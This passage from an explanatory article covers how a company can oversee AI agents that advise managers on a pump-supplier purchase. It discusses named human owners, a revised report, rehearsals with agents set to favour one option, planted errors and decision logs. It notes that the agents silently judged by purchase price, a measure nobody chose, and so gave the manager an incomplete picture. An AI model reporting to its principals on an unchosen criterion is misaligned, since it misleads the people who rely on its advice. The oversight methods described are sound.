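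The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. It also tested a warning about errors, whereas the agents' preference for purchase price is a bias rather than an error. Three more models might share that bias and give the recommendation a green light.

Finally, a named person is responsible for each agent's work, including the reporting agent's. For example, the financial controller checks the finance agent's figures and choice of measure, and the company's lawyer checks the legal agent's work. Someone who knows the business has a fair chance of noticing that a cost comparison leaves out repairs. Naming a responsible person also makes managers less likely to feel vaguely that the software shares the responsibility, a feeling Wiles and colleagues may have found in some managers.

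This step probably takes the most staff time. If five owners each spend half an hour on it, it adds two and a half hours of work, which is reasonable for a contract worth almost 900,000 a year but not for an order of office chairs. An owner with too many agents to check will also start approving them by habit.

### What the manager reads now

After the fact sheet, the new report begins: "The finance, operations and legal agents recommend B. The procurement agent recommends A, because A's price is fixed and the estimate of its failure rate comes from one trial of 500 pumps. B is cheaper in total unless A's failure rate is below 2.25%. All four agents run on the same model and used your criterion of total cost."

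The threshold is easy to check. Each percentage point of failures means 400 pumps and costs 24,000, so B's advantage of 18,000 disappears if A's failure rate falls by 0.75 points:

3% − (18,000 / 24,000) = 2.25%

With 15 failures in 500 pumps, A's true failure rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 5%, so A may still be the cheaper supplier. The manager could ask A to pay for any repairs above a 2% failure rate. If A agreed, it would cost at most 888,000, or 6,000 less than B. This option was hard to think of when the report gave only the purchase price.

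The manager's own criterion, total cost, influenced all three votes for B, so they are not independent findings. But she chose that criterion and can reconsider it, whereas nobody had chosen purchase price as a measure.

If she still disagrees with the agents, she could call in a colleague. Berger and colleagues tested a rule under which a person and an AI judge a case independently, and a second person decides only if they disagree. In all ten of their datasets, the rule was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers calculated these results by pairing judgements people had already made, so nobody has yet seen how the rule would work in an office.

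If the manager had also relied on purchase price, she would have agreed with the four agents, and the rule would not have sent the choice to a colleague. Even with a review, the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong.

### Rehearsals with random leans

To measure how strongly the agents influence its managers, the company can turn old purchases into rehearsal cases. As in the Anthropic trial, it flips a coin to decide which option the agents favour in each case. The company should tell managers in advance that some rehearsals use agents set to favour one option, and it should keep these agents out of live decisions.

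Suppose 40 managers judge one case each. When the agents lean towards A, 17 of 20 managers choose A. When the agents lean towards B, 6 of 20 do. The flip rate, defined earlier, is:

17/20 − 6/20 = 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55

Reversing the agents' lean therefore changes the share of managers who choose A by 55 percentage points. The standard error is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 20) = 0.13

The true figure probably lies between about 30 and 80 points. That range is precise enough to show that the influence is substantial, but not to compare safeguards. Suppose 40 other managers use the redesigned process, and A is chosen by 14 of 20 in one group and 8 of 20 in the other. The flip rate is then 30 points. The improvement of 25 points has a margin of error of about 39 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take about 100 managers in each of the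 four groups.

Few companies can spare 400 managers for this. Having each manager judge several cases would help, though less than getting the same number of extra judgements from new managers, because one person's answers tend to be similar. It would also make sense to test the redesigned process as a whole before testing which steps caused any improvement.

### Planted errors and a log of decisions

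A flip rate measures how much the advice influences managers but not whether it harms their decisions, so the company also needs to plant errors in some of the advice to measure overreliance. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians judged six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. One group's advice contained deliberate, serious errors, and that group scored significantly lower, even though all physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training.

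In a rehearsal, the company could change A's failure rate in the finance agent's text from 3% to 0.3%, leave the correct figure in the fact sheet, and count how many managers notice. The rehearsal also needs cases without errors, because otherwise a manager who rejects everything would look like an excellent reviewer. *Human review*, an audit guide from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, suggests a similar "mystery shopping" exercise with deliberately misleading information. The guide concerns decisions that use personal data, but the method works equally well for choosing a pump supplier.

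The ICO also expects organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why, but the override rate alone can mislead. Suppose the log covers 50 purchases. In 30 of them, the manager's first view matched the agents' recommendation, and she kept it. In the other 20, she switched to the agents' choice 15 times and overrode them 5 times. Her override rate is only 10%, which could mean that she and the agents usually agree, but she gave way in 75% of the cases where they disagreed.

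*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that the 30 matching cases can't show reliance because nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or her own judgement. The log therefore needs to record the person's first view, as in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, along with each agent's separate answer, the final choice and the reason for it.

Even a complete log can't show whether giving way was right, because the company never learns how the rejected supplier would have performed. But it can check the forecasts for the supplier it chose. If it buys from A, it will know within a year whether 3% of the pumps fail, so the log should include each agent's figures as well as its recommendation.
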